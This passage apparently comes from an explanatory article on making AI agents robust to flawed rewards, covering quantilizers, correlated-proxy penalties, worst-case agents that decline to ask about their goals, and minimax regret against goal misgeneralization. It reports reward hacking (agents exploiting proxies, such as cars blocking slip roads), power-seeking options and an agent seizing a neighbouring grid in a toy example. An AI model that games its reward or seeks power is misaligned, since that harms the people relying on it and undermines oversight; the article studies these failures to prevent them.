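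Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games in which the written reward left out part of what the designer wanted. They did better than agents that fully optimised the written reward, all of which exploited its flaws. But only one quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation, in a game about making a one-legged robot hop. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one that met the conditions of the theorem. Carey suggests that practice may differ from theory because the program has only samples of the trusted behaviour and can only approximate the distribution $Q_q$.

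Long tasks are a further difficulty. An agent that samples from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps may make a course of action ten billion times more likely than it was under the trusted policy. Sampling from the top tenth of complete policies keeps the factor at ten, but the designer then needs a distribution over complete policies. According to a 2026 reply in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

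The guarantee is also only as good as the trusted policy. Turner and Tadepalli apply their power-seeking results to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. Such a quantilizer is not based on human behaviour, so if most of its high-scoring options involve seeking power, it will probably choose one of them.

### Proxies that stop working

Quantilization relies on the assumption that a trusted policy does little hidden harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead assumes that the written reward, or *proxy*, is correlated with the true reward in the situations a trusted base policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. An agent that maximised average speed had its cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway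 moved freely while the cars on the slip roads stayed stuck.

Let *r* be the correlation, and let *x* be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy. Let *d* be the square root of the χ² divergence, a measure of how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. For example, an agent that spends all its time in a tenth of the situations the base policy visits, in the same proportions, has a χ² divergence of 9 and a *d* of 3. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward is at least

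$$\frac{1}{r}\Bigl(x-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;d\Bigr).$$

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into an explicit worst-case problem. Their ambiguity set contains every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy. They fix the mean and standard deviation of these functions under the base policy, which also gives them a common zero point and scale. The lowest gain in the set is

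$$r\,x-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{d^2-x^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The second term is the most the agent can lose on the rest of the true reward, which is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. The table shows both bounds for a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation.

| Distance from the base policy, *d* | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Lowest gain found by Liu and colleagues |
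|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.79 |

The two expressions always change sign at the same point, so the same policies count as no worse than the base policy under both. The expressions can still rank those policies differently.

In five environments, Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on their bound. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The figures are comparable only within a row. The KL penalty, the usual one for language models, compares only the agent's choices of action.

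| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

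Comparing situations matters in the insulin case because a slightly lower dose each time looks like a small change in the agent's actions, but over many steps it moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For the language model, which gives a single answer, comparing situations is the same as comparing actions.

These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose it that way. Liu and colleagues choose *r* by the worst-case result instead, but concede that there is no principled way to find its best value. The values they chose in their experiments ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Their agents remained competitive with those of Laidlaw and colleagues on the true reward and had better worst-case results, though the worst-case comparison favours them because they optimised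 for that measure.

Their method is particularly strict about situations the base policy never visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward there, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low, and in theory the agent avoids these situations entirely. In practice, a neural network has to estimate how unfamiliar each situation is, and agents still visited some that the base policy never did. Training the network for longer made such visits significantly less common. Liu and colleagues excluded the runs with these visits from their reward figures and reported the frequency of the visits separately, so the reward figures omit the cases the theory treats as most dangerous.

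They also worry that a very broad set makes the agent overcautious. A second version of their method allows only reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. It did best when the worst case used those features, but did less well when the true reward included a feature missing from training. A narrower set thus allows better performance if the designer has described it correctly, but gives less protection if not.

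### Whether the agent would want to learn its goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be an important way to deal with uncertain rewards. But a worst-case agent will ask only if the answer raises its lowest utility. Suppose its operators have either goal A or goal B, and the agent loses 1 unit of utility by asking which.

| Plan | Goal A | Goal B | Lowest | Average |
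|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act for A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Act for B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Here the worst-case agent asks, and so does a Bayesian that gives the two goals equal weight, because each possible answer lets them do much better than the compromise.

Now suppose that acting for B is impossible, so the compromise is the best available action for goal B. Asking is then worth 9 if the goal is A and 3 if it is B. The Bayesian still asks, since asking is worth 6 on average. The worst-case agent keeps to the compromise, because asking would lower its worst case from 4 to 3. Even if asking carried no penalty, the agent would have no reason to ask.

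An agent that takes a new minimum over reward functions at every step also has no use for the answer, for the same reason that it had nothing to learn about the pump whose valve settings could change at any time. A designer who wants an agent to ask about its goal may therefore have to give up the per-step minimum, which worked best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, or add a separate rule that makes the agent ask.

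### Minimising regret instead

An agent that minimises its greatest regret would ask in both cases. Under each model, it compares a policy with the best policy for that model:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{m\in M}\Bigl(\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{m,\pi'}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}[U]\Bigr).$$

When acting for B is impossible, asking has a regret of 1 under either goal. The compromise has a regret of 6 if the goal is A.

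If all policies do equally well under some model, they all have zero regret there, so that model can't affect a choice based on regret. Infra-Bayesian agents also ignore such a model, provided it is a separate hypothesis.

The next table gives the greatest regret of each option in the power-supply example.

| Models in the set | Continue | Ask | Take power | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, outage | 6 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
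| Calm, outage, backfire | 6 | 3 | 10 | Ask |
| All four | 6 | 10 | 10 | Continue |

With all four models, the regret rule reaches a decision where the maxmin rule doesn't, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't take power. Suppose the set contains only the calm and outage models, and the agent gains the option of seizing a neighbouring region's grid, worth 0 if all is calm and 10 in an outage. The best achievable result in an outage rises from 6 to 10, which raises the greatest regret of asking to 7 and that of taking power only to 4. The agent rejects the new option, whose greatest regret is 10, but adding it breaks the tie between asking and taking power in favour of taking power.

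Regret has been more useful for training agents. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues studied programs that design mazes for a learning agent. If the program is rewarded only when the agent fails, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing. They instead rewarded the program for the agent's regret, which is zero in an unsolvable maze. The program then has to find mazes that the agent could solve but doesn't.

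In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use this idea against *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

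Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the highest average return could therefore produce this mouse, which would fail if the cheese were usually elsewhere after training. Minimising the greatest regret to within 0.01 is a stricter requirement. The mouse can see the maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has zero regret. A policy whose greatest regret is within 0.01 of zero must be within 0.01 of the best return in every maze, however rare that maze was in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that maximising the lowest return can still lead to the wrong goal when some mazes allow only a low return.

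They compared ordinary training on random mazes with regret-based training in three environments. In the corner environment, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1 percent, and some did so at lower shares. In the environment where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1 percent of mazes to have the cheese away from the dish to learn the right goal. The most advanced method learned the right goal in all three environments at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001 percent.

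That method calculated the highest achievable return exactly, which is rarely possible outside small mazes. When it had to estimate that return from the best one so far, it did worse than ordinary training in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The mouse rarely got high returns by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimated regret there was low and the program didn't choose those mazes often enough. The method also needs a reward that reliably reflects the true goal in these rare mazes, where a designer is most likely to have written the reward badly.
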